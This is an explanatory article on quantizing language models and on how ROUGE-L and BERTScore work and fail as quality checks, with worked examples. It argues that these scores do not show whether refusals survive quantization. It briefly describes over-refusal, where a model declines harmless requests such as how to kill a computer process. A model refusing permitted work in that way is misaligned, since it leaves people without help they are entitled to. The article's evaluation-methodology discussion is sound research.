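# BERTScore, ROUGE-L and other quality checks for quantized language models

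## Quantized models and the quality check before release

Quantization makes a language model smaller by storing its weights in fewer bits. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a modest model has billions of them. Developers usually publish them in a 16-bit number format, FP16 or BF16. A quantized copy keeps most of them in 8, 4 or even 2 bits, so it needs a fraction of the memory and can run on hardware too small for the original. But nearly every stored weight is slightly wrong. Before releasing or deploying a quantized copy, people normally compare its output with that of the unquantized model, the 16-bit baseline, and accept it if quality has barely changed.

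The quality check before release tests how well the quantized model performs. Whether a pass is also evidence about safety, such as whether the model still declines to explain how to build a bomb, is a separate question, though people often treat the two as one.

### What rounding does to a weight

A 4-bit quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen levels, because four bits can represent only sixteen values. Some parts of a model have much larger weights than others, so a single set of levels would fit the whole model poorly. Quantizers therefore divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale, the distance between neighbouring levels. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the simplest 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The scheme puts 32 weights in each group and stores each weight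 as a whole number from −8 to 7. Multiplying that number by the group's scale gives an approximation of the original weight.

In an example with eight weights, the one with the largest absolute value is −0.80, so a scale of 0.80 ÷ 8 = 0.10 places it exactly on the lowest quantization level.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
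| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| −0.36 | −3.6 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| 0.58 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

The average error here is about 0.024. It depends heavily on the largest weight in the group, because that weight sets the scale for all the others. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) treats this problem as the main obstacle to 4-bit storage. If −0.80 were −2.40 instead, the scale would have to be 0.30, the average error would rise to about 0.061, and three of the eight weights (0.07, 0.12 and −0.04) would round to zero.

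Smaller groups limit this damage, but every group has to store its own scale. With 32 weights at 4 bits each and one 16-bit scale, a group takes 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. "Bits per weight" refers to this average, including the scales.

The effect of a weight's error depends on the number the weight is multiplied by. Each layer multiplies its weights by incoming numbers, called activations, and adds up the products. The error of 0.04 on the weight −0.36 shifts the sum by 0.04 if the activation is 1, and by 0.8 if it is 20. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the next layer then starts from slightly altered values and adds errors of its own. Much of the skill in quantization is in choosing the rounding so that the larger errors fall on weights that are multiplied by smaller activations.

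### GGUF levels, AWQ and GPTQ

GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports several quantization levels. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, the K marks a family called k-quants, and the M stands for the medium variant. K-quants pack 256 weights into a block and divide the block into smaller groups, each with its own scale. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K* reference page, a Q4_K block holds 128 bytes of 4-bit values and 16 bytes of scales and minimums, or 4.5 bits per weight. A Q4_K_M file stores some parts of the model more precisely, so the whole file averages about 4.9 bits per weight. By default, the quantizer tries to keep the rounding error in the weights small and uses no sample text. The user can add an importance matrix, or imatrix, by running a text of their choice through the original model. The llama.cpp documentation gives a WikiText file, drawn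 from Wikipedia, as an example. The tool records the squares of the activations that each weight is multiplied by, and the quantizer then counts errors more heavily for weights where these values are large.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that chooses rounded weights Ŵ to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's outputs with the original weights W and with the rounded ones, given the same activations X. The method rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. For example, if the weights −0.36 and 0.12 always receive the same input, their exact sum is −0.24, and rounding each to the nearest 0.10 gives −0.40 + 0.10 = −0.30. GPTQ would round −0.36 to −0.40, raise the other weight from 0.12 to 0.16 to compensate, and round that to 0.20. The sum is then −0.20, which is closer to −0.24,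 although 0.20 is further from 0.12 than 0.10 is. The activations come from sample text, which in the original work was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of web pages. GPTQ stores each weight in 3 or 4 bits, and scales for groups of 128 weights add roughly 0.15 bits per weight.

AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, is also meant to keep the layer's output unchanged, but it rescales weights before rounding them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observe in *AWQ* that the small fraction of weights multiplied by large activations matter far more than the rest. If the weight of −0.36 from the earlier example has a large input, AWQ can double the weight to −0.72 and halve the input, which leaves their product unchanged. With the scale still at 0.10, −0.72 rounds to −0.70, which amounts to −0.35 after halving. The error is 0.01, compared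 with 0.04 from plain rounding. The gain varies from weight to weight. If the multiplier is too large, the rescaled weight becomes the largest in its group and makes the grid coarser for the others, so AWQ searches for the multipliers that change the layer's output least. Its sample text is a small set of passages from the Pile, a general collection of training text. Lin and colleagues mostly use groups of 128 weights, and at 4 bits, one 16-bit scale per group brings the total to about 4.1 bits per weight.

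One model can have dozens of quantized copies. Each copy, called a build, is made with a particular method, bit width and settings. Two builds with the same nominal bit width can contain quite different weights.

### Why people quantize, and whose copy they run

The most obvious reason to quantize a model is to save memory. Frantar and colleagues point out that a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 326 GB at 16 bits, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists the following figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

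| Level | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (unquantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 59 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 70 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |

The Q4_K_M file is less than a third of the size of the original, which is roughly enough of a reduction to run the model on a laptop instead of a workstation. The quantized model is also more than twice as fast, because smaller weights take less time to read. The processor has to read through the weights to produce each token, and at small scale this takes longer than the arithmetic. Running a model locally also keeps the data on the user's machine and works without an internet connection.

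The runtime is the software that loads the file and generates the text. llama.cpp is the usual runtime for GGUF files. Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models locally, builds on it. AWQ and GPTQ builds often run in Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. All of these runtimes turn the stored whole numbers back into approximate weights as they compute.

The developer of a model typically evaluates the 16-bit version and publishes the results, and somebody else then makes the quantized copy that people run. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how quantized models drift from their originals, used GGUF downloads of seven models. Six came from third-party uploaders such as bartowski and mradermacher, and one came from the model's developer, the Qwen team at Alibaba. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found no record in the registry pages or file metadata that anybody had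 checked whether such files work. The Qwen team says in its *llama.cpp* guide that it withholds quantization mixtures that "just [do] not work", and suggests that users look elsewhere in the community for any that are missing.

Conversion can also introduce errors unrelated to rounding. Patodiya recounts that in 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers found a fault in older conversions that made the runtime split its input into tokens by the wrong rule. It can also be hard to reconstruct what an uploader did. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that the pages describing popular GGUF downloads omit settings needed to rebuild the files exactly. For most downloads, the developer's published scores were measured on different weights from those in the file. Jokar notes that some large models of 2025 and 2026 are exceptions, because their developers released them in 4-bit form, and a few of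 those developers had trained the model with the rounding in place.

### What a quality check observes

Whoever wants to know if a build is still good has four broad kinds of test to choose from.

- Accuracy tests, often multiple-choice ones such as the exam-style collection MMLU, observe how often the model picks the right answer.
- Perplexity observes how much probability the model gives to each successive token of a text that already exists.
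- Text-overlap and embedding scores observe how closely a generated answer resembles a reference text, whether by shared words in order (ROUGE-L) or by the meaning of words in context (BERTScore).
- Judge models, which are language models that grade or label another model's replies, observe whatever their instructions ask them to look for.

Perplexity deserves its formula, since it is the figure that people quote most for GGUF files. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually occur in the text, then

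perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is usually measured on WikiText-2, which also comes from Wikipedia. The model only assigns probabilities to this human-written text and doesn't generate any. Many multiple-choice tests work in much the same way, by comparing the probabilities of the listed options.

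Judge models evaluate the text that a model generates, but they have biases. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answers of quantized and unquantized models to 80 questions, they noticed that it tended to favour whichever answer came first, so they ran every comparison in both orders, for a total of 160.

### From quality to safety

Safety includes truthfulness, freedom from social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions). Refusal is the safety behaviour that bears most directly on quantized models. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, an evaluator sends the model a fixed list of such requests, for instance from AdvBench, and labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance, either by searching for stock phrases like "I cannot help with that" or by using a judge model.

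A high score is not enough by itself, because a model that refused every request would score 100. A build can get worse by answering more harmful requests or by refusing more harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Evaluators who want a complete assessment also measure the second problem, called over-refusal.

None of the quality checks requires a harmful request, yet they are often the only checks a quantized model has to pass. According to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a quantized model is usually accepted when its task accuracy stays close to the original's, which leaves open whether it is truthful and safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) describes the reasoning behind this practice, which is that unchanged quality scores mean unchanged safety,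 so a direct test of refusal can wait or be skipped.

A quality score is an average over the test prompts. If these include few or no harmful requests, the score can stay the same after quantization even if the model's replies to such requests change. When thousands of ordinary answers are as good as before, it still seems reasonable to expect that refusals are intact too, because the same weights produce both and rounding appears to have disturbed them very little.

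How much this matters in practice has to be tested, and Kadadekar sets a demanding standard for doing so. A quality check can stand in for a safety test only if its relationship to safety has the same direction across model families and quantization methods, and if it does not pass builds whose refusals have deteriorated while their text still looks fine. It is not enough that quality and safety tend to fall together across some collection of models.

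## ROUGE-L: scoring shared words in order

ROUGE-L is the oldest of the three quality scores that Kadadekar compares with refusal, and the only one that can be calculated by hand. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004), which describes a software package for judging automatic summaries. Summarization contests at the time relied on people to read each summary and estimate how much of a human-written one it covered. Lin's package instead counts the words the two summaries share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

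Lin compared ROUGE scores with three years of human ratings from the Document Understanding Conference, a summarization contest. He averaged each system's scores over many documents and correlated the averages with the average human ratings. ROUGE-L did well on summaries of single articles and on headline-length summaries, and less well on summaries that combined several articles. Because the test used averages for whole systems, it is weak evidence that the score of any single summary is reliable.

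### Finding the longest common subsequence

A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting some of its words and keeping the rest in order. The remaining words don't have to be next to each other in the original text. "The model request" is a subsequence of "the model refused the unsafe request", but "request the model" is not. The longest common subsequence, or LCS, of two texts is the longest subsequence they share.

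Trying every possible deletion would take far too long, so programs build the answer up from shorter pieces. Let c(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the candidate (the text being scored). Then:

- c(i, j) = 0 if i or j is 0.
- c(i, j) = c(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if word i of the reference is the same as word j of the candidate.
- c(i, j) = the larger of c(i − 1, j) and c(i, j − 1) if the two words differ.

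Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* gives the same rule as a short function that calls itself on ever shorter texts. This works for a sentence, but on long texts the function solves the same small problems repeatedly. Storing each result in a table avoids the repetition. The table below compares the reference "the model refused the unsafe request" (down the side) with the candidate "the model accepted the unsafe request" (along the top).

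| | the | model | accepted | the | unsafe | request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **model** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **refused** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **the** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **unsafe** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **request** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 5. A 20-word reference and a 200-word candidate need 4,000 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly.

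### From shared words to a score

Let L be the length of the LCS, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the candidate. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces, R = L/m. Precision is the share of the candidate that comes from the reference, P = L/n. ROUGE-L combines them in a weighted F-score:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P).

A larger β gives recall more weight. Most current software sets β to 1, which reduces the formula to F = 2L/(m + n), or twice the number of words shared in order divided by the total number of words in both texts. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many publications multiply them by 100.

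In the table above, L is 5 and both sentences have 6 words, so the score is 10/12, or 0.83. The candidate gets this very high score even though it states the opposite of what happened. The next table compares this candidate with three others for the same reference.

| Candidate | Words | Shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model accepted the unsafe request | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| request unsafe the refused model the | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
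| the the the the the the | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| the request was unsafe so the model said no | 9 | 2 | 0.27 |

The faithful paraphrase scores lowest, below the word "the" repeated six times. It also shares "request" and "unsafe" with the reference, but in a different order, so ROUGE-L can't count them along with "the model". ROUGE-L also gives "refused" the same weight as "the", although the meaning of the sentence depends on "refused". BERTScore was designed partly to handle paraphrases.

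The second row contains exactly the words of the reference in reverse order. Its ROUGE-1 score would be perfect, but its ROUGE-L score is half that because ROUGE-L takes word order into account.

### How length moves the score

Suppose the reference has 20 words. One answer has 200 words and shares 15 of them in order with the reference. Another has 25 words and shares 12 in order.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
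|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, 15 shared | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| 25 words, 12 shared | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The long answer covers more of the reference but scores about a quarter as much as the short one. With a very large β, only recall would count and the long answer would win. Lin used such a setting for the summarization contests, where length limits kept systems from matching more words by writing more. Chatbots have no such limit, and with β at 1 their answers lose points for every extra word, whether it is padding or a useful explanation.

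Even a candidate that contains the whole reference can't score above 2m/(m + n), which is 40/220, or 0.18, for the 200-word answer.

This causes trouble when people use the score to decide whether an answer is correct. Researchers who study hallucination, in which models fluently state false things, commonly count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined this rule using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to trivia and search questions. Among the Mistral answers it plotted by length, those longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. The ceiling explains this, because a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words, and the right answer to a trivia question is usually a name or a date.

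Repetition has the same effect. If a correct 10-word answer contains all of a 5-word reference, it scores 0.67. Repeating that answer five times lowers the score to 0.18, although the facts are the same. A quantized model can also score higher than its 16-bit baseline merely by giving shorter answers, so anyone comparing the two should check answer lengths before interpreting a ROUGE-L delta (the quantized score minus the baseline's).

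### Settings that change the number

Two people can score the same texts with ROUGE-L and get different results, partly because it has two versions. The documentation of Google Research's *rouge-score 0.1.2*, a widely used Python package, describes both. The first, *rougeL*, ignores line breaks and treats each text as one long sequence. The summary-level version, *rougeLsum*, treats line breaks as sentence boundaries. It compares every reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the matching words (the "union-LCS").

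Suppose a reference has the sentences "the model refused" and "the user left" on separate lines, and a candidate has the same two sentences swapped. *rougeL* treats each text as one sequence, so only 3 of the 6 words match in order and the score is 0.50. *rougeLsum* compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence, finds a full match for both, and gives 1.00. If the line breaks are lost, *rougeLsum* treats each text as one sentence and also gives 0.50. The package has an option to split the text into sentences, but the user has to turn it on.

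The score also depends on whether words are stemmed, or cut back to a common stem. Google Cloud's example compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman". The score is 0.75 without stemming and 1.00 if a stemmer first reduces "killed" to "kill". Stemming is off by default in both the ROUGE code that Hugging Face distributes and the version that Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* documents.

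ROUGE-L also requires the text to be split into words, or tokenized. The standard tokenizer in *rouge-score* converts everything to lower case and replaces any character other than an unaccented Latin letter or a digit with a space. "Can't" becomes "can" and "t", neither of which matches "cannot", so "I can't help with that" scores only 0.73 against "I cannot help with that", although the two refusals mean the same thing. The tokenizer also removes all text in Arabic or Chinese script, unless the user supplies a different tokenizer, which the Hugging Face code allows.

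A prompt may have several reference texts. If the earlier example had a second reference, "the request was unsafe so the model declined", the paraphrase that scored 0.27 would score 0.82 against it. Lightning AI keeps the best score by default, which here is 0.82, whereas averaging the two would give 0.55.

These problems matter mainly because few papers report how they computed their scores. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that only about 5% listed their settings and about a third named their software. It also compared common packages with Lin's original program and found that 76% of the papers' software citations were to packages with scoring errors. Since most papers name no package, readers usually can't tell which published scores are affected. Comparing a quantized model with its baseline is safer than comparing scores from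 two papers, provided the same person scores both models with the same code, though an error in that code can still distort the difference.

### Agreement with human judges

ROUGE has long had sceptics. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that the score predicts how useful a summary is in practice, and a student project he describes found it a poor predictor. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic scores, notes that comparisons with human judgement often find no correlation or inconsistent correlations. This is partly because the studies differ in their tasks, statistics and quality of human ratings.

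Recent results are more mixed. In *CUS-QA* (2025), native speakers marked models' answers to questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. On the text questions, the ranking of models by ROUGE-L correlated at 0.83 with their ranking by human-marked correctness, though this figure is rough because only a handful of models were tested. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.79 for a judge model. Most of the right answers contain the name of a place or person, which favours word matching because names leave little room for paraphrase.

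*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between correlations for model averages and for single outputs. ROUGE-L's correlations with a human rater and a judge model were between 0.73 and 0.93 across the averages of nine models, depending on the rater and the statistic, but only between 0.31 and 0.52 across individual outputs. Averaging helps because lucky and unlucky word choices in different answers tend to cancel out.

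Even on a single kind of task, ROUGE's agreement with grades can vary with the material. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, reports a correlation of 0.68 between ROUGE and blind human grades on 45 solutions, 30 of them written by people. For model-written solutions graded by a judge model, the correlation ranged from 0.69 on one collection of cases to 0.25 on another.

Averaging can't remove a difference in style that runs through all of a model's answers. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025), an Arabic benchmark, first ranked 22 models mainly by summary-level ROUGE-L. SILMA-9B, a small model, came out ahead of GPT-4o and several much larger models. The team read some of the outputs and found that SILMA-9B was terse. When the reference was the single word "Paris", it gave a matching short reply, while other models wrote 25 words or more. A one-word match scores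 1.00, and a 25-word sentence that contains the same word scores 0.08. Three human judges then rated every model's answers to 254 questions, and their ratings put GPT-4o first and SILMA-9B eighteenth.

Al-Matham and colleagues also had a language model extract the answer from each reply before scoring it. The table gives the correlation with human ratings for four of the 13 categories and the average over all 13.

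| Category | ROUGE, full reply | ROUGE, extracted answer | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Program execution | −0.15 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Creative writing | −0.51 | −0.48 | 0.82 |
| Summarization | −0.39 | −0.75 | 0.93 |
| Average of 13 categories | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Removing the surplus words fixed most of the problem in question answering, so length was clearly a large part of the cause. But it made things worse for summaries, the task Lin designed the score for. Arabic grammar adds another difficulty because the word for "the" is attached to the noun, so "book" doesn't match "the book".

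*The Illusion of Progress* reports the worst figure for ROUGE-L. Three annotators marked 200 answers, and their agreement with the 0.3 rule was only 0.14, compared with 0.72 for a judge model. But the sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge model disagreed, so one of the two had to be wrong on each of those. On the full sets of questions, ROUGE-L looks much better. Given one answer that the judge model marked correct and one it marked incorrect, ROUGE-L scored the correct one higher about 88% of the time for Llama and 82% for Mistral. So ROUGE-L ordered the answers reasonably well, and much of the trouble came from the fixed cutoff.

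The Arabic result may be less worrying for quantization. SILMA-9B and GPT-4o are unrelated models that write differently, whereas a quantized build normally writes much like its baseline, so most of the bias should cancel when the two are compared. This no longer holds if rounding changes how the model writes.

### What a ROUGE-L check can catch

ROUGE-L works best where the right wording is nearly fixed, such as in names and dates, passages copied from a document, standard phrases, and lists whose order matters. A model that starts to get these wrong will usually lose points. ROUGE-L is also good at detecting collapse, in which a badly quantized model sometimes repeats a word until it hits the length limit. For example, 200 repetitions of "the" would score 0.02 against the six-word reference used earlier. If this happens on a sizable share of the prompts, the average drops noticeably.

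MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, uses ROUGE-L in roughly this way. It lets hardware companies optimise a given model as long as the output stays close to the original's. When it added Llama 2 70B, its task force considered perplexity and MMLU, but neither takes the whole generated text into account, so it chose ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The prompts are 24,576 questions from Open Orca, a dataset that includes a million answers from GPT-4. The unoptimised 32-bit model gets a ROUGE-L of 28.6162 out of 100, and a submission has to reach at least 99% of that (28.33) or 99.9% (28.59), depending on the category.

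Even the original model scores below 0.3. The score is useless as a grade, but a sudden drop in it would show that an optimisation had broken something. The task force evidently saw that ROUGE alone was too loose a check, because it also required the average answer length to stay within 10% of 294.45 tokens, or between about 265 and 324.

For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, MLCommons requires at least 99% of the 16-bit model's ROUGE scores on summaries of news articles. This task contains no requests for the model to refuse.

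## BERTScore: matching words by their meaning in context

ROUGE-L gives paraphrases little credit. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of "people like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars". The two sentences mean almost the same thing but share only the word "cars", so their ROUGE-L is 0.25. BERTScore measures how similar two words are, so "imported" can earn partial credit for matching "foreign".

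### Turning words into vectors

Computing a BERTScore requires a language model other than the one under test. The original choice was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT reads a text and produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token, rather than writing an answer. Google trained it to fill in missing words, so words that fit the same gaps tend to have similar vectors. Researchers call these vectors contextual embeddings because they also depend on the surrounding text. For example, the word "bank" has different vectors in "the river bank" and "the bank approved the loan".

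Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

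### Matching, precision and recall

BERTScore compares every token of the reference with every token of the candidate. Suppose the reference has two tokens and the candidate has three, with these similarities:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Candidate token 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference token 1** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Reference token 2** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
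| **Best match** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens, and precision is the average of the best matches for the candidate tokens. With m reference tokens, n candidate tokens and similarities s(i, j), the formulas are:

- R = (1/m) × the sum over i of the largest s(i, j) in row i
- P = (1/n) × the sum over j of the largest s(i, j) in column j
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

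In the example, recall is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77, and F1 is 0.81. Most people who report "the BERTScore" mean F1.

This matching is greedy, so it pairs each token with its best match even if that match is already paired with another token. Here the second and third candidate tokens both match reference token 2. Unlike ROUGE-L, the matching also ignores position, so word order affects the score only through the embeddings.

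Zhang and colleagues also tried giving rare tokens more weight. A token that occurs in k of the M reference texts gets the weight −ln(k/M). With 100 references, a token that occurs in 90 of them has a weight of 0.11, and one that occurs in 2 has a weight of 3.91. If these were the two reference tokens in the example, recall would fall from 0.85 to 0.80, because the second token, which has the poorer match, would get nearly all the weight. The weighting helped with image captions but made no consistent difference to translations. It could also make a safety test less reliable, because if 90 of 100 references were refusals containing "cannot", that word would barely affect the score.

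### What a change of 2 points means

Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a floor, b, by averaging the score over a million random pairs of sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b),

which turns the floor into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. Each language and embedding model has its own floor. For RoBERTa-large, the relative of BERT that Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, it is about 0.83. A rise in the raw score from 0.92 to 0.93 then becomes a rise from 0.53 to 0.59, so 1 raw point turns into about 5.9 rescaled points.

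| Floor b | 1 raw point after rescaling | Raw change behind 2 rescaled points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rescaling) | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 0.34 |

Rescaling never changes which of two builds scores higher, but it can change whether a build stays within a fixed tolerance, such as the 2 points that Kadadekar allows. With a floor of 0.83, a loss of 2 raw points becomes nearly 12 rescaled points.

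The embedding model affects the score even without rescaling, because different models produce different vectors and therefore different similarities. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, choosing which layer of each to take the vectors from, and concluded that no configuration was clearly the best. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), which covers the same collection of quantized models as Kadadekar's study, uses F1 with DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli, another relative of BERT. Its definition of the score doesn't mention rescaling, but anyone applying a 2-point limit would need to know whether the scores were rescaled.

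Fixed cutoffs have the same problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its BERTScore is at least 0.8, because this cutoff best matched its human raters' judgments. With raw RoBERTa-large scores, the average pair of unrelated sentences would pass the same cutoff.

### The first comparisons with human ratings

The early evidence for BERTScore came mainly from machine translation. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with BLEU, the usual word-overlap score for translations, by checking both against human ratings of 149 translation systems from a 2018 competition. The table shows some of the correlations with the human ratings.

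| Translations into English | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From German, averages of 16 systems | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| From Turkish, averages of 5 systems | 0.657 | 0.499 |
| From German, single sentences | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| From Chinese, single sentences | 0.178 | 0.264 |

BLEU already did well on most system averages, so BERTScore's clearest improvement was on single sentences, though the correlations there were still modest. The Turkish result probably means little because it rests on only five systems. When Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing real systems' outputs, BERTScore was ahead on Turkish too, by 0.760 to 0.586.

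BERTScore's correlation with human ratings can vary widely depending on whether precision, recall or F1 is used. In a test of 12 image captioning systems, the correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision, compared with 0.09 for ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, where it was the most reliable of the three.

They also tested pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured the probability that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions, ROUGE-L reached 0.74 and BERTScore 0.76. On the pairs with swapped words, ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69. Context evidently helps BERTScore with word order, but many false paraphrases still scored higher than true ones.

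### One vector for the whole answer

Chatbot answers are often much longer than translations and captions, which are usually single sentences. *SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared several automatic scores on the answers that 12 models, ranging from the original LLaMA to GPT-4, gave to 252 everyday instructions. Human experts had written a reference answer for each instruction, and people graded the models' answers from A to D.

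They also proposed a simpler score, SemScore, which computes one vector for the entire answer and one for the entire reference, then takes the cosine similarity of the two. It doesn't match tokens, so it has no precision or recall. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, was trained on a billion pairs of sentences to give similar vectors to sentences that belong together.

The table shows how well three of the scores ranked the twelve models, which form 66 pairs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a score puts in the same order as the human grades, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

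| Score | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 7 |

SemScore's lead over BERTScore thus comes from one pair of models, and BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-L comes from two pairs. This is weak evidence that either embedding method is better than word overlap at ranking models. These 12 models also differed from each other much more than a typical quantized build differs from its baseline.

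SemScore depends on its embedding model too. When Aynetdinov and Akbik replaced that model with the DeBERTa model they had used for BERTScore, τ was 0.870 if they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, but only 0.756 if they used the vector of a special token meant to represent the whole text.

The third quality score in Kadadekar's comparison, "coherence", is a SemScore. The name "coherence" is a little misleading because the score measures how similar an answer is to a reference, not whether the answer is coherent.

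### Tests with altered text

Researchers introduce a known error into a good text and check whether the score falls, because correlations with human ratings don't show which mistakes a score tends to miss.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added errors step by step to summaries and translations written by people. The errors included negated sentences, swapped names and dropped words. A metric passed a test if its score kept falling as errors were added. BERTScore passed most of these tests, including negation and swapped names.

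BERTScore's F1 failed to register the damage when researchers cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose and cancelled out the change. The researchers suspect that different summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning, so cutting off the end removes the words that match worst. A quantized model that stops too early could keep the same F1 for this reason. The researchers recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. But recall alone can reward summaries that include too much. When the researchers submitted the whole article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, although F1 dropped from 0.223 to 0.065.

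*DEMETR*, a collection of 31,000 altered translations by Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), covers 35 kinds of error. Each altered translation differs from the original in only one way, such as an antonym that changes "relieve the pain" to "relieve the pleasure". Scores based on language models, including BERTScore, detected far more of the errors than word-overlap scores did. BERTScore changed a lot when words were left untranslated but only a little when gender was changed, which Karpinska and colleagues class as a critical error. Scores based on language models also sometimes failed to separate trivial errors, such as a repeated word or missing punctuation, from ones that change the meaning.

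#### Wrong answers that resemble the reference

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) has the most relevant results for quantization. In its first experiment, BERTScore rated a correct translation above one or two incorrect ones 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BERTScore's accuracy was 100% when the error came from an ambiguous word but only 42.9% for function words, as in "You're crazy, are not you?" Some of these categories contain only a handful of examples, so their percentages are rough.

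A second experiment used German sentences that each had a flawed machine translation, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. The reference was either the corrected version or the independent translation, and BERTScore had to give the other one a higher score than the flawed translation.

| Error in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Corrected version as reference |
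|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
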